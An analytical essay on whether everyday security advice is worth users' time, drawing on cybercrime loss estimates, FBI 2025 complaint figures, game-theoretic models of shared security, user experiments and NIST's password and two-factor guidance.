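Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer whom McAfee had listed as a contributor to its report, told ProPublica that the intellectual quality of the trillion-dollar estimate was "below abysmal". In 2012 he and seven colleagues published a more careful account, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton, Böhme and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise.

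They separated costs that other estimates had combined. According to the security firm Flare's summary in *The Changing Costs of Cybercrime* (2019), direct costs are the damage to victims, indirect costs fall on society (for instance, when people stop trusting online shops), and defence costs are spending on prevention such as spam filters. The effort users put into following security advice is also a defence cost, though no one is billed for it.

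Clayton (2020), a co-author, gave the headline figures in a set of slides. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars per person, frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars, and crimes that exist only because of computers cost about ten cents. Defence cost around $100 in the slides, but tens of dollars in the 2019 paper's abstract, which Schneier (2019) quotes in *The Cost of Cybercrime*. Both times, Clayton and his co-authors concluded that it would be rational to spend less on defences such as antivirus software and firewalls, and more on responding to crime, above all on catching the criminals.

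That supports Herley's view that precautions can cost more than the crimes they are aimed at, but less strongly than it appears to, because these losses, like the ones Herley used, already reflect the defences in place. The authors did not think online crime was trivial. By 2019 they reported that about half of all property crime, by volume and by value, took place online.

### What the FBI counts

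The newest official American figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate an email account to divert a company's payments, accounted for $3 billion. Phishing and spoofing drew the most complaints, 191,561, but only $215.8 million in losses, or about $1,100 per complaint.

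Complaints avoid the worst problem of surveys because nobody extrapolates them to the whole population. A false report of $50,000 adds only $50,000 to the FBI's total. But the total covers only what people choose to report, so a rise may mean more crime, more reporting or both.

The phishing figure can also omit losses that began with a phishing email, because the FBI gives each complaint a single crime type. If the email leads to a diverted payment, for example, the loss can be counted as business email compromise. The report separately describes about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, in which criminals often pose as a bank's support staff. Those victims lost $359.7 million, more than the total for phishing.

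### Why the totals may be too low

The errors that Florêncio and Herley described can also make loss estimates too low. If the top 0.01% of victims suffer 11% of the harm, as their wealth model implies, about nine in ten surveys of 1,000 people will include none of these victims. If respondents answer honestly, those surveys will underestimate losses by about 11% on average. Victims may also be less willing than other people to answer questions about the crime. The paper is a strong case against trusting the surveys, but it doesn't show that the true losses are small.

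Maass and Rajagopalan pointed out that firms may not report a breach for fear of losing customers, and that many never discover one, because a thief who copies a design leaves the original in place. Nick Akerman, a lawyer who contributed to McAfee's report, thought the problem was "enormous" but impossible to express in dollars.

Loss figures can omit much of the cost of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints and $32.3 million in losses, an average of less than $9,000 per complaint. That total excludes lost business, time, wages, equipment and the cost of repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. The Joint Research Centre mentions a single ransom demand of €9.8 million, made to a Portuguese energy company in 2020.

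Financial losses don't capture other kinds of harm. The FBI received 11,316 reports of sextortion, which is blackmail over sexual images, from people under 20. Their recorded losses average $115 each, which reflects almost none of what happened to them. The FBI adds that shame and fear often stop these victims from asking for help. H in Herley's formula can include distress, but he counted only money and time.

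### A minute a day at today's losses

These figures make it possible to redo Herley's calculation. If 250 million American adults are online, compared with his 180 million, and an hour of their time is worth $30, about twice his rate, a minute a day costs each person $182.50 a year and the country $45.6 billion. The 250 million and the $30 are both round guesses.

The break-even times below assume that the advice prevents every crime in the row.

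| Reported losses in 2025 | Loss per adult | Break-even time a year at $30 an hour | At Herley's $14.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing ($216 million) | $0.86 | 1.7 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Phishing, business email compromise, personal data breaches and identity theft ($4.8 billion) | $19 | 38 minutes | 79 minutes |
| All crimes reported to IC3 ($20.9 billion) | $84 | 167 minutes | 346 minutes |

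A minute a day is 365 minutes a year, which is more than the losses in any row would justify. For phishing alone, it is about 211 times too much. Counting victims' time hardly changes this. It adds 2.2 minutes a year at Herley's victimisation rate, and would add only 22 even at Gartner's, which was ten times higher than estimates made without surveys. Herley's estimate of phishing losses is low, but his conclusion about a minute a day would hold even if the true losses were a hundred times higher.

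It depends much more on which crimes careful reading of web addresses could prevent. The second row includes crimes that often begin with a deceptive message or a stolen password, which shrinks the gap to a factor of about ten. If victims report only a tenth of those losses, which is quite possible, a minute a day of reading addresses roughly breaks even. But that would require the reading to prevent all of these crimes, and it can't, because nobody will spot a false web address in an email that a criminal sends from a supplier's real account.

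The trillion-dollar forecasts would support the opposite conclusion. A loss of $10.5 trillion a year is about $1,300 for each of the world's eight billion people. If their time is worth $30 an hour, that would justify each person spending about seven minutes a day on precautions. Security managers, who have their own reasons to welcome high figures, could use a number like that to defend almost any rule.

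Whether low-effort advice is worthwhile depends heavily on the loss estimate. The three-second weekly check of a web address (2.6 minutes a year) has to prevent two-thirds of the harm to be worthwhile if we count only reported phishing losses and victims' time, but only 7% if we use the money in the second row.

A few victims bear most of the losses, which makes surveys unreliable but also strengthens Herley's case for giving advice only to the people at risk. The average complaint of business email compromise involved $123,000, and most people never approve a company's payments. If five million Americans do, and each spends a minute a day confirming new bank details by phone, their time costs about $900 million a year. The calls would have to prevent at least 30% of the reported losses to cover that cost.

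## Models of security in which one person's neglect harms others

The most serious objection to the argument that people are right to reject security advice is that Herley's formula leaves out the harm one person's neglect does to others. People can each make the choice that is best for them and still all end up worse off than if everyone had followed the advice.

### Two people and one precaution

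In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bomb was in a bag that had been checked in at Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. An airline that screened its own passengers' luggage thoroughly still depended on the screening at other airlines. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this problem and extends the model to computer networks, fire safety and vaccination.

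In the two-person version, Anna and Ben each decide whether to pay c for a precaution. Without it, each has a probability p of suffering a loss L from a direct attack. The precaution eliminates that risk. If Ben neglects it, Anna also has a probability q of suffering the same loss through him, and her own precaution does not reduce that risk. A second attack adds no further damage.

If Ben has taken the precaution, Anna faces only the direct risk, and paying is worthwhile if

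c < pL

If Ben has not, Anna's expected cost is c + qL if she pays and pL + (1−p)qL if she doesn't. The factor (1−p) avoids counting the loss twice. Paying is cheaper if c + qL < pL + (1−p)qL, which simplifies to

c < pL(1−q)

This limit is lower because, with probability q, the loss reaches Anna through Ben anyway and she has wasted her money.

Suppose that p is 0.1, q is 0.2, L is $1,000 and c is $90. The two limits are then $100 and $80, and the price of the precaution lies between them. The expected costs are:

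| | Ben protects | Ben neglects |
|---|---|---|
| Anna protects | $90 each | Anna $290, Ben $100 |
| Anna neglects | Anna $100, Ben $290 | $280 each |

Anna saves $10 by matching Ben's choice, whether he protects his computer or neglects it. Both protecting their computers is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by switching alone, and so is both neglecting them. But protecting both computers costs the pair $180 in total, while neglecting both costs them $560.

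This bad outcome is fairly easy to escape, because Anna will pay as soon as she believes that Ben will. A subsidy of $11 to one of them would also be enough, because it would make protection worthwhile for that person whatever the other did, and the other would then want to pay too.

If the precaution costs more, say $150, neither will pay for it even if the other does. Each then faces an expected loss of $280, which they could have avoided by paying $150 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance that the other will pay doesn't solve it, because each does better by not paying whatever the other does. A fine of more than $70 for neglect would solve it.

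The q in this example is high for an ordinary virus. In their version for computers, Kunreuther and Heal assume that q is no greater than p, since a virus has to infect one computer before it can spread to the next. A higher q is more realistic for an intruder who uses Ben's machine mainly to reach Anna's. If q is 0.1, there are still two stable outcomes, but only when the precaution costs between $90 and $100.

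The incentive weakens as the network grows. If k other people neglect their computers, and each of those computers independently infects Anna's with probability q, her precaution is worth pL(1−q)^k. In the example, that is $80 with one careless colleague, $51 with three and $13 with nine. If the precaution costs $60, people will keep paying for it when two colleagues are careless, but a third makes it cost everyone else more than it is worth. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for this kind of tipping in groups whose members differ.

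These results depend on the assumption that a precaution is useless against infections from inside the network. That is reasonable for a filter that checks only outside traffic, but a software update often blocks an infection wherever it comes from. This makes it more like a vaccine, which Kunreuther and Heal treat separately. The more people go without a vaccine, the more it is worth to the next person, so some people get vaccinated and others rely on them. Widespread neglect therefore doesn't destroy the private incentive to update a computer, although too few people may still update.

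### Who does the work when protection is shared

Free riding means relying on other people's effort, and how much of it happens depends on how individual efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian distinguished three ways they can combine and illustrated them with the walls of a city.

In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when the whole city builds one wall. Let P(x) be the probability that the wall holds after a total effort of x, and P′(x) the increase in that probability from a little more work. Someone who gains v if the wall holds, and pays c for each unit of effort, wants work to continue until

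v·P′(x) = c

The person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost wants the most work done. Once that person has done it, everybody else's best choice is to do nothing. But if n people each gain v, the group should continue until n·v·P′(x) = c, which takes more effort than that person will supply. If everyone is identical, the total effort they supply stays the same as the group grows, while the ideal total rises.

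Attacks that flood a website with traffic roughly fit this case, because their force grows with the number of infected devices and each owner contributes very little. The website has the most to lose, so it buys protection while the device owners do nothing. Varian pointed out that the "wrong" person may end up doing the work, since whoever gains most from safety is not always the one who can provide it most cheaply. Fixing a camera's software at the factory may well be cheaper than defending every website the camera could help attack.

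In the weakest-link case, everyone's security depends on the least careful person, just as a wall protects only as well as its lowest part. Nobody gains by taking more care than that person, and nobody can free ride, because anyone who takes less care reduces their own safety too. People therefore match one another's effort. They may settle anywhere from no effort up to the level preferred by the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. A company is close to this case if any employee's password opens its customer records. Its security depends on the employee who finds the rules most burdensome, and a larger staff is more likely to include someone who finds them very burdensome. Making the rules easier for that employee would do more good than urging everyone else to take more care.

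In the best-shot case, there are several walls, and security depends only on the strongest one. As in the total-effort case, one person does the work and the rest free ride. For example, a security researcher who finds a flaw and gets it fixed can protect millions of people who did nothing.

The remedies also differ. When security depends on total effort, Varian recommended charging the person who can prevent a failure at the lowest cost for the losses it causes others. This generally does not work when security depends on the weakest link, because everyone has to contribute. In that case, a court should set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it.

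### What infected devices do to strangers

The best evidence on the size of spillover harm comes from botnets, networks of infected devices that a criminal controls remotely. Operators often use them for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which the devices send a target so much traffic that it can't respond to real visitors.

The Mirai botnet spread in 2016 by trying factory-set passwords on cameras, routers and video recorders. That October, attackers used it against Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites. The cameras kept working, so their owners had little reason to notice anything wrong.

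Later botnets have been much larger. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four of them, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), their operators had hijacked more than three million devices and sold other criminals access to them. Court documents allege that the four botnets issued at least 316,000 attack commands in total. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. Some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars.

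Some of the harm falls on people who share an internet provider with the owners of infected devices. In October 2025 the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) quoted Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network company Netscout, who said that most providers could handle large incoming attacks, but many were far less prepared for attacks from their own customers' devices. Later that month the site reported outgoing attacks of more than 1.5 terabits per second, which had seriously affected several broadband operators. The traffic was often heavy enough to slow or interrupt service for customers who had no infected devices.

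The attacks continued after the police operation. Cloudflare (2026), which sells protection against them, stopped more than 8,200 an hour in the third quarter of 2026, as attackers moved to shorter and more frequent strikes. The quarterly total was 18.2 million network-layer attacks, up 38% (The Hacker News, 2026). These counts show how common the attacks are but reveal little about the damage, since an attack that Cloudflare blocks may cost the target nothing beyond its subscription.

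Whether securing a device is worth the owner's time depends heavily on the missing damage figure. As a rough calculation, suppose that each of the 316,000 attack commands did $1,000 of harm on average, and that one neglected device in 50 ends up in a botnet. Both numbers are guesses. The harm would total $316 million, or about $105 for each of the three million devices. Neglecting a device would then cost strangers about $2.10 on average, which equals four minutes of the owner's time at $30 an hour. At $10,000 an attack it would equal 42 minutes, and at $100 only 25 seconds. At $1,000 an attack, a single quick update would be worth the owner's time, but checking every gadget in the house each month would not.

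Even this calculation overstates what one owner can achieve, because it gives every device an equal share of the harm. Removing one device from a botnet of hundreds of thousands won't save a website that the others can overwhelm. The harm is a better reason for action by those who can fix many devices at once. The response to KimWolf was close to Varian's best-shot case. The botnet reached devices behind the protection of their owners' home networks, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that its spread slowed somewhat after the security firm Synthient publicly disclosed the flaw it was using.

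### Whether Herley's total already includes this harm

A strong bank password mostly benefits the customer and the bank, while updating a router or leaving an AI model's safety features in place largely benefits strangers. Much other advice protects both the user and other people. Updating a laptop may save its owner's files from ransomware and keep the laptop out of a botnet, and a good password on a work account protects colleagues as well as the employee.

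Herley added up costs and benefits across all users, so his total includes some of the harm that one user does to another. If Anna's infected computer sends Ben a phishing email and he loses money, his loss belongs in the national total for phishing. But when Herley tested whether advice cost more than the whole problem, he counted only direct losses or victims' time. Neither figure includes the harm to a shop whose website goes offline or a household whose connection slows down because of a neighbour's camera.

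The omission probably matters little for his three examples, because password rules, checks of web addresses and certificate warnings mainly protect the user's own account. Work accounts are the main exception. He made no such calculation for software updates. He only cited a report that an unpatched Windows computer would be infected within 12 minutes, and remarked that users might then wonder why they should take even basic precautions. His figures therefore give no reason to reject advice about updates, which has a much larger shared benefit.

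Even with a complete total, users' refusal would not be evidence that advice costs more than it saves overall. In the $150 version of the example, Anna and Ben both refuse the advice, although following it would cost them $300 together and avoid an expected loss of $560. Their refusal shows only that the precaution costs each of them more than it saves that person.

### Warnings that use up other people's attention

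The harm that one user's neglect does to others is a reason to ask more of users, but these requests can harm others too. Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argued that every false alarm or needless prompt harms everyone else who may need the same user's attention. This harm is an externality in the usual economic sense, but the designers of warnings cause it rather than careless users.

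Suppose an employee reads ten warnings a month carefully and clicks through the rest. A software maker adds a warning that prevents an expected loss of 50 cents, but the employee reads it instead of a bank's warning that would have prevented an expected loss of $3. The software maker can correctly claim a benefit of 50 cents, even though the change has increased total expected losses by $2.50. Better wording doesn't help if it only makes the employee more likely to read the new warning instead of the bank's.

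Böhme and Grossklags discussed, as one remedy, a Pigovian tax on the use of people's attention, which is a charge equal to the harm that use does to others. There is no obvious way to collect such a tax. Redmiles and colleagues summarise Böhme and Grossklags's advice as rationing the number of interactions instead of only improving the design of each one. A browser maker or an employer could do this by limiting the number of warnings it shows and making designers compete to have theirs included.

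The argument is theoretical and, like Herley's case for effort-neutral advice, depends on users having no attention to spare. If they have none, a campaign to make everyone update their routers could make them less responsive to fraud warnings, even though the updates would protect strangers. Automatic updates avoid most of this conflict because they provide the shared benefit without requiring the owner's attention each time.

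## Experiments on whether people weigh security costs against risks

Game-theoretic models assume that people weigh the burden of a precaution against its benefit. Redmiles and colleagues tested that assumption with their simulated bank.

### A bank with a known chance of being hacked

They recruited 150 American workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Each worker opened an account and had to log in once a day for five days. Some began with $5 and could lose it by failing to log in. Others began with $1 and earned another dollar a day, up to $5. At the end, workers kept whatever was in their accounts.

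The bank told each customer that they had a 1%, 20% or 50% chance of a "hack" that would empty their account. Customers knew that a random draw, not a real hacker, decided whether this happened. They could turn on two-factor login, with a code sent by text message, and the bank told them whether it would stop 50% or 90% of hacks. In all, 125 people finished the first round, and 107 of them finished a second with newly assigned odds.

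If H is the chance of a hack and P is the share of hacks that two-factor login stops, it was worth using when

cost of the time it takes < P × H × $5

Redmiles and colleagues valued time at $4.97 an hour, the average wage on Mechanical Turk. Based on how long the steps took, they put the cost of setting up two-factor login and using it five times at about 26 cents. It was never worthwhile at a 1% risk, where it saved at most 4.5 cents, but always worthwhile at a 50% risk, where it saved at least $1.25.

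| | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose optimally, round one | 33% | 48% | 63% | 48% |
| Chose optimally, round two | 46% | 58% | 75% | 58% |
| Enabled two-factor login, round one | 67% | | 63% | 51% |
| Enabled two-factor login, round two | 54% | | 75% | 56% |

The shares of optimal choices determine the enabling rates at low and high risk, because enabling was always wrong at low risk and always right at high risk.

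People choosing at random between two options would choose optimally half the time, so the 48% in round one is no better than chance. The 58% in round two is only a little better, and a group of 107 people choosing at random would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

The steep rise with risk in the share of people who chose optimally isn't good evidence that they weighed the odds. If 65% had enabled two-factor login without looking at the odds, 35% would have chosen optimally at low risk and 65% at high risk, which almost exactly matches the round-one results. Better evidence comes from the study's statistical model, which separates the effects of the different conditions. In that model, people were more likely to enable two-factor login when the stated risk was higher or the protection was better. The raw figures also show this by round two, but the groups were small, with about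 16 people in each of the eight combinations of conditions.

The odds of enabling two-factor login were 2.3 times as high among people who began with the $5 as among those who had to earn it, although both could finish with the same amount. This is an endowment effect, the tendency to value something more once you own it. Most people also repeated their first choice in round two, even though their odds had been reassigned. The odds of enabling two-factor login in that round were 83 times as high for those who had enabled it in round one (plausible range 21 to 326). Redmiles and colleagues call this anchoring, but a steady dislike of typing codes would have the same effect. People who had been slow to log in during the first round were slightly less likely to enable it in the second, as you would expect if they were taking their own time into account.

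The results for medium risk are the least certain. The paper's introduction puts the share of this group that chose optimally at 58% and then 69%, but its results section gives 48% and 58%. *Do Users Make Rational Security Decisions?*, a poster by Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson on the same experiment, applies the 69% only to people who had enabled two-factor login, which may explain part of the mismatch. The right choice is also unclear. At a 20% risk, two-factor login saved 50 cents, and the researchers assumed that for people who declined it, the cost was twice the average, or about 52 cents. They also describe a new draw every evening to decide whether an account was hacked, but their formula counts the risk only once. If each draw used the full 20%, the chance of a hack over five nights was 67%, and two-factor login was clearly worthwhile.

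### Too much protection at low risk

When the risk was low, two-thirds of the first-round customers chose protection that wasn't worth its cost. If people reject security advice because they correctly judge it a bad bargain, these customers should have refused it. Careless users who never think about security would also have refused it.

It may not have been much of a mistake. It cost each of them less than 26 cents' worth of time, and only if they could have sold those scattered seconds at the full wage, as Herley also assumed. If their time was worth a tenth of the wage, two-factor login would have cost each of them 2.6 cents and saved 2.5 to 4.5 cents.

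The 37% who declined it at high risk gave up far more, passing up a saving of at least $1.25 to avoid about 26 cents of effort. Some may have been unwilling to give a phone number to an unfamiliar website, which the formula doesn't account for, but otherwise they seem to have simply protected themselves too little.

### Protecting everyone or only those at risk

Redmiles and colleagues used their timings for a thought experiment about offering two-factor login on Mechanical Turk itself. They supposed that a quarter of the workers had weak passwords and a 20% chance a year of being hacked, while the rest had a 1% chance. Two-factor login stopped half of the hacks, and a hacked worker lost a week's earnings from the site. The weekly results per 1,000 workers were:

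| | Cost of time | Losses prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses two-factor login | $275 | $148 | $126 loss |
| Only those who gain from it use it | $32 | $128 | $96 gain |

Targeting keeps most of the benefit because a minority bears most of the risk. A worker who keeps $741 in the account and logs in daily gains from two-factor login if the yearly risk is above about 4.9%, while for one who keeps $52 there the threshold is 68%.

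The authors acknowledge that the risks are arbitrary, and the result is sensitive to them. The calculation also counts each worker's setup cost for two-factor login every week, although they would set it up only once. Without the repeated charge, the loss from protecting everyone falls by about half, to roughly $62. Requiring two-factor login for everyone would then break even at an average risk of about 8% a year, compared with the 5.75% that the invented inputs imply. The thought experiment supports Herley's case for targeted advice, but a real website can't use it to decide whether to make two-factor login compulsory.

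### Paying people to run an unknown program

In *It's All About The Benjamins*, Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011) asked how little money would persuade people to ignore a basic security rule. They offered Mechanical Turk workers the chance to "get paid to do nothing" by downloading a program, without being told what it did, and running it for an hour. The program was harmless, but the workers had no way of knowing that. The payment rose each week for five weeks.

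| Payment | Viewed the task | Ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

For half of the downloads, the program requested full control of the computer, which made recent versions of Windows display a warning. This had no detectable effect. The higher payments also attracted people who were more cautious. Those paid 50 cents or more rated such downloads as more dangerous than those paid less did, and their copies of Windows were more up to date. Everyone who answered the exit survey had run the program, although about 70% of them knew that running unknown programs was dangerous.

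More than half of the people who saw the $1 offer didn't run the program, so Christin and colleagues went too far in concluding that users put no significant economic value on the security of their computers. Those who did run it had some reason to think it was safe, because they had clicked through a consent form for a university study. Workers on online forums also vouched for the task because it paid on time and antivirus software hadn't flagged it, though neither fact ruled out an attack.

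Accepting the dollar may have been a good deal for the individual. At least 16% of the computers that ran the program already had malware on them, and an owner who hasn't noticed one infection may not notice another. If the program had added the computer to a botnet, most of the harm would have fallen on strangers. People weighed the payment against their own inconvenience, as the cost explanation predicts, but left out the harm to others.

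Rewards can also improve security. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) studied 84 software engineering students in 14 teams. Some teams earned bonus points towards their grade when automated scanners found fewer security problems per line of code than before. Their code had significantly fewer problems per line than the code of teams whose bonuses did not depend on the scanners. The scanners also counted some faults that had little to do with security, so the students may partly have learned to lower the scanners' counts rather than to write more secure code.

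### When nobody states the odds

Real users aren't told that their risk is 20%. *Framing Effects on Online Security Behavior* (Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and colleagues, 2020) came closer to ordinary life. In a Spanish laboratory, 120 people shopped online with money the researchers gave them. They knew that careless behaviour raised the chance of a simulated attack, which would cut their pay, but they didn't know which actions counted as careless.

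All 120 participants chose a secure connection, although it meant waiting a minute and typing a password, and 92 of them paid €2 to buy from a trusted seller when an untrusted one offered the same picture free. But only 33 logged out at the end, which took one click. Skipping any of the three precautions raised the risk of attack by the same 12 percentage points, so if people had been weighing effort against risk, logging out should have been the most popular. The connection choice came straight after a pop-up that told them to navigate safely, while nothing prompted them to log out. Whether they noticed a precaution seems to have mattered more than the effort or money it required.

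The wording of the pop-up had a smaller effect. When it warned participants that they could lose money, their choices carried an average attack risk of 28%, compared with 33% when it mentioned the money they could win.

Experience can also teach people to take too little care. In *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*, Aharonov-Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) had people operate a simulated system in which an update cost 10 points and removed the risk of a failure that cost 100. The best strategy was to update at the first opportunity. People did so less often when updates were sometimes free, apparently because they planned to wait for a free one and then forgot. In a similar experiment, *Update now or later?*, participants learned from experience to delay updates, even though updating at once was better.

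This is the opposite of the mistake at the simulated bank, and may be due to how people learned the odds. Reading "1%" prompts people to think about a hack. But when people skip an update, usually nothing bad happens, and each time that makes the next update look like a waste of points. Most people learn about online attacks from experience like this.

### Bounded rationality and Herley's account

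Redmiles and colleagues describe their participants as boundedly rational, meaning that they considered some costs and risks, missed others, and relied on habits such as repeating an earlier choice. Herley explains ignored advice by its cost alone. If people are boundedly rational, they may also ignore advice because they overlook a risk or act out of habit, and these causes need different remedies.

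Present bias is the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits compared with later ones. Frik, Malkin and colleagues found in *A Promise Is A Promise* that reminders and promises made people more willing to install updates and turn on two-factor login, but not to set up automatic backups. The study measured only intentions. *Protect Me Tomorrow*, a series of online experiments with more than 3,000 people, also tracked what participants did. When people could put off changing a compromised password, more agreed to change it eventually, and no fewer changed it immediately. Most who promised to change it later did so.

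These people evidently thought the change was worth making, so its total burden was not what stopped them. Present bias may explain the delay, but they may also have sensibly waited for a quieter moment, when the change would be less of a burden. Herley could accept this second explanation.

People also misjudge risk when they stand to earn money by getting it right. In *Morshed* (2020), 145 students spread 24 units of defence over the links of a computer network, and could earn $7.50 if an attack failed in a round chosen at random. *BASCPS* (2020), which covers the same experiment, shows that over ten rounds they learned to put more into the most important link, but their habit of spreading defences too widely barely changed. They found out after every round whether the attack had succeeded, an advantage that users at home lack.

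Bounded rationality also has a weakness, since a researcher can label almost any unexpected choice a bias. *Nudging Users to Change Breached Passwords Using the Protection Motivation Theory* (2024) cautions that leaving a breached password unchanged can be reasonable for someone who has protected the account in another way. An observer who sees only the unchanged password would count it as a mistake.

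Herley's calculation about phishing can be right even if no user has ever made it. But the experiments undermine his use of users' behaviour as evidence, because people who overpay for protection against a stated 1% risk and skip worthwhile updates are not reliable judges of which advice is worth their time.

### Small stakes and high risks

Herley's argument relies on banks refunding victims and on attacks being rare. The simulated bank gave no refunds, and its hacks were far more common than real ones. Even the low risk of 1% over five days is about 200 times the phishing rate Herley used, 0.37% a year. Participants also didn't have to spend hours sorting things out after a hack.

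Customers of the simulated bank also had only one precaution to consider for five days, on a site they had been asked to evaluate. People who accept one code a day in a short study may well refuse it when it is added to dozens of other demands.

An experiment with higher stakes would be hard to arrange. At Herley's phishing rate, the chance of a hack in any five days is about 0.005%. If two-factor login stops half of the hacks and takes 26 cents' worth of time, each participant's account would have to hold about $10,000 for the protection to be worth the time.

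## What the advice achieves: passwords, two-factor login and phishing training

Herley needed to know how much a precaution lowers the risk of an attack, the Δp in his formula, to decide whether it was worth the burden. In 2009 he mostly had to guess. Researchers have since measured how well forced password changes keep intruders out, and have tested phishing training on thousands of staff at several large employers.

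### Forced password changes

A company that makes its staff change their passwords every 90 days is trying to lock out intruders who have already stolen one. This works only if the intruder can't guess the new password. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) tested this on the password histories of more than 7,700 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina.

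The researchers wrote a program that guessed a user's new password by making small changes to the old one, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2" or "dance#7" into "dance#78". It ordered its guesses using pairs of old and new passwords. An attacker who knew the old passwords and had a stolen file of hashed new ones could use this method to find the new password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. On a live login page, where guesses are limited, fewer than five guesses on average were enough for 17% of accounts. People who had made such changes before tended to do so again, and for them the share of accounts that could be broken using the stolen file rose to 63%.

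Zhang and colleagues could compare only the passwords they had cracked, so their sample probably leaves out the strongest ones, and the true shares may be lower. Even on their figures, a forced change would shut out an online intruder 83% of the time. But as Herley noted, forced changes don't help when a thief uses the password before it expires.

Suppose that four password changes a year take two minutes each, or $4 worth of time at $30 an hour, and that locking out an intruder saves $1,000. If a change locks out the intruder 83% of the time, the changes pay for themselves only if about one account in 200 (0.5%) has an undetected intruder each year who would otherwise remain after the deadline. That is higher than the 0.37% of users who, on Herley's figures, fell for phishing of any kind. The rate might be that high among a bank's system administrators, but it is unlikely to be across a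 whole workforce.

### NIST's reversal

Regular password expiry had been standard practice for over 25 years when Zhang and colleagues published their results. NIST later advised sites in its login standard that they "should not" require periodic changes or mixtures of character types. In September 2024, Dark Reading reported that NIST had changed this to "shall not" in a new draft, making the advice a requirement. NIST approved the final text in May 2025. Sites must still force a change when there is evidence that a password has been compromised.

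The North Carolina results also help explain why rules about character types achieve so little. Zhang and colleagues listed eight kinds of change that people make to an old password, and at least half of them affect only digits and symbols. When people have to change a password, the digit they added to satisfy a character rule is the easiest part to alter.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the chapter with the new rules, assigns most of the work to the site, which must limit login attempts, store passwords in a form that resists offline guessing, and reject any password on a list of common or leaked ones. This is close to what Herley proposed. The one new burden on users is that a password must now have at least 15 characters if it is an account's only protection. Eight are enough if the site also requires a second factor.

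If the seven extra characters take two seconds to type, someone who logs in daily spends 12 minutes a year on them. That is slightly more than the ten minutes that preventing all the fraud on PayPal would have justified in 2008. A password manager removes this burden by storing passwords and filling them in. NIST's guidelines require sites to allow password managers, but they are voluntary for private organisations, so a company can keep its 90-day rule.

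### Reused passwords

*Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) listed the ban on reusing passwords among the old rules that recent research had challenged, along with forced changes and the ban on writing passwords down. But Herley's view that reuse poses almost no risk is now hard to defend because of an attack called credential stuffing. Attackers take email addresses and passwords leaked from one site and use software to try each pair on many other sites. They need only one guess per account, so a limit on login attempts does little to stop them. A long, random password doesn't help either once it has leaked in readable form.

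Herley's typical user used each password on 3.9 sites. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of sites leak their passwords in a given year. A particular account's password then has a 2% chance of leaking if it is unique, but nearly 8% if it is used on 3.9 sites. For any low leak rate, this much reuse roughly quadruples the risk. This strengthens the case for a separate password on each account that matters, though not for 25 separate passwords.

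### Two-factor login and passkeys

Two-factor login blocks most credential stuffing, because an attacker with the right password still lacks the phone. Whether it is worth the time depends mainly on how often the site asks for a code. At the simulated bank, setting it up and logging in five times took a total of about three minutes, which is consistent with 90 seconds for setup and 20 for each code.

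The FBI's 2025 loss figures for phishing, business email compromise, personal data breaches and identity theft add up to about $19 per American adult. The table shows what share of those losses a second factor would have to prevent to pay for itself in its first year, if time is valued at $30 an hour.

| How often the site asks for a code | Time in the first year | Value of the time | Share of losses it must prevent |
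|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 5.5 minutes | $2.75 | 14% |
| Once a week | 19 minutes | $9.40 | 49% |
| Once a day | 2 hours | $62 | More than all of them |

A site that remembers the customer's own laptop and asks for a code only occasionally can plausibly pass this test, but a site that asks every day can't, at least for an average customer. The result also depends on which losses a second factor could stop. Losses from the account takeovers that the FBI describes separately were only $1.44 per adult, too little to justify even a monthly code. For an employee who approves payments, a daily code is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a business email compromise, with an average loss of $123,000, by at least 0.05 percentage points.

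Phishers can steal login codes however often a site asks for them, and NIST classes codes sent by text or from an app as not phishing-resistant. NIST has also stopped accepting a method in which the user only compares two numbers and taps to approve. Attackers had learned to send repeated requests until the account owner approved one to make them stop.

Passkeys remove the code. A passkey is a cryptographic key that a phone or computer creates for one web address. When the owner logs in, the site sends a random number, the device signs it after a fingerprint or PIN check, and the site verifies the signature. The browser checks the address, a task Herley thought too much to ask of people. It will not use the key at any other address, so a look-alike page receives nothing an attacker can use to log in.

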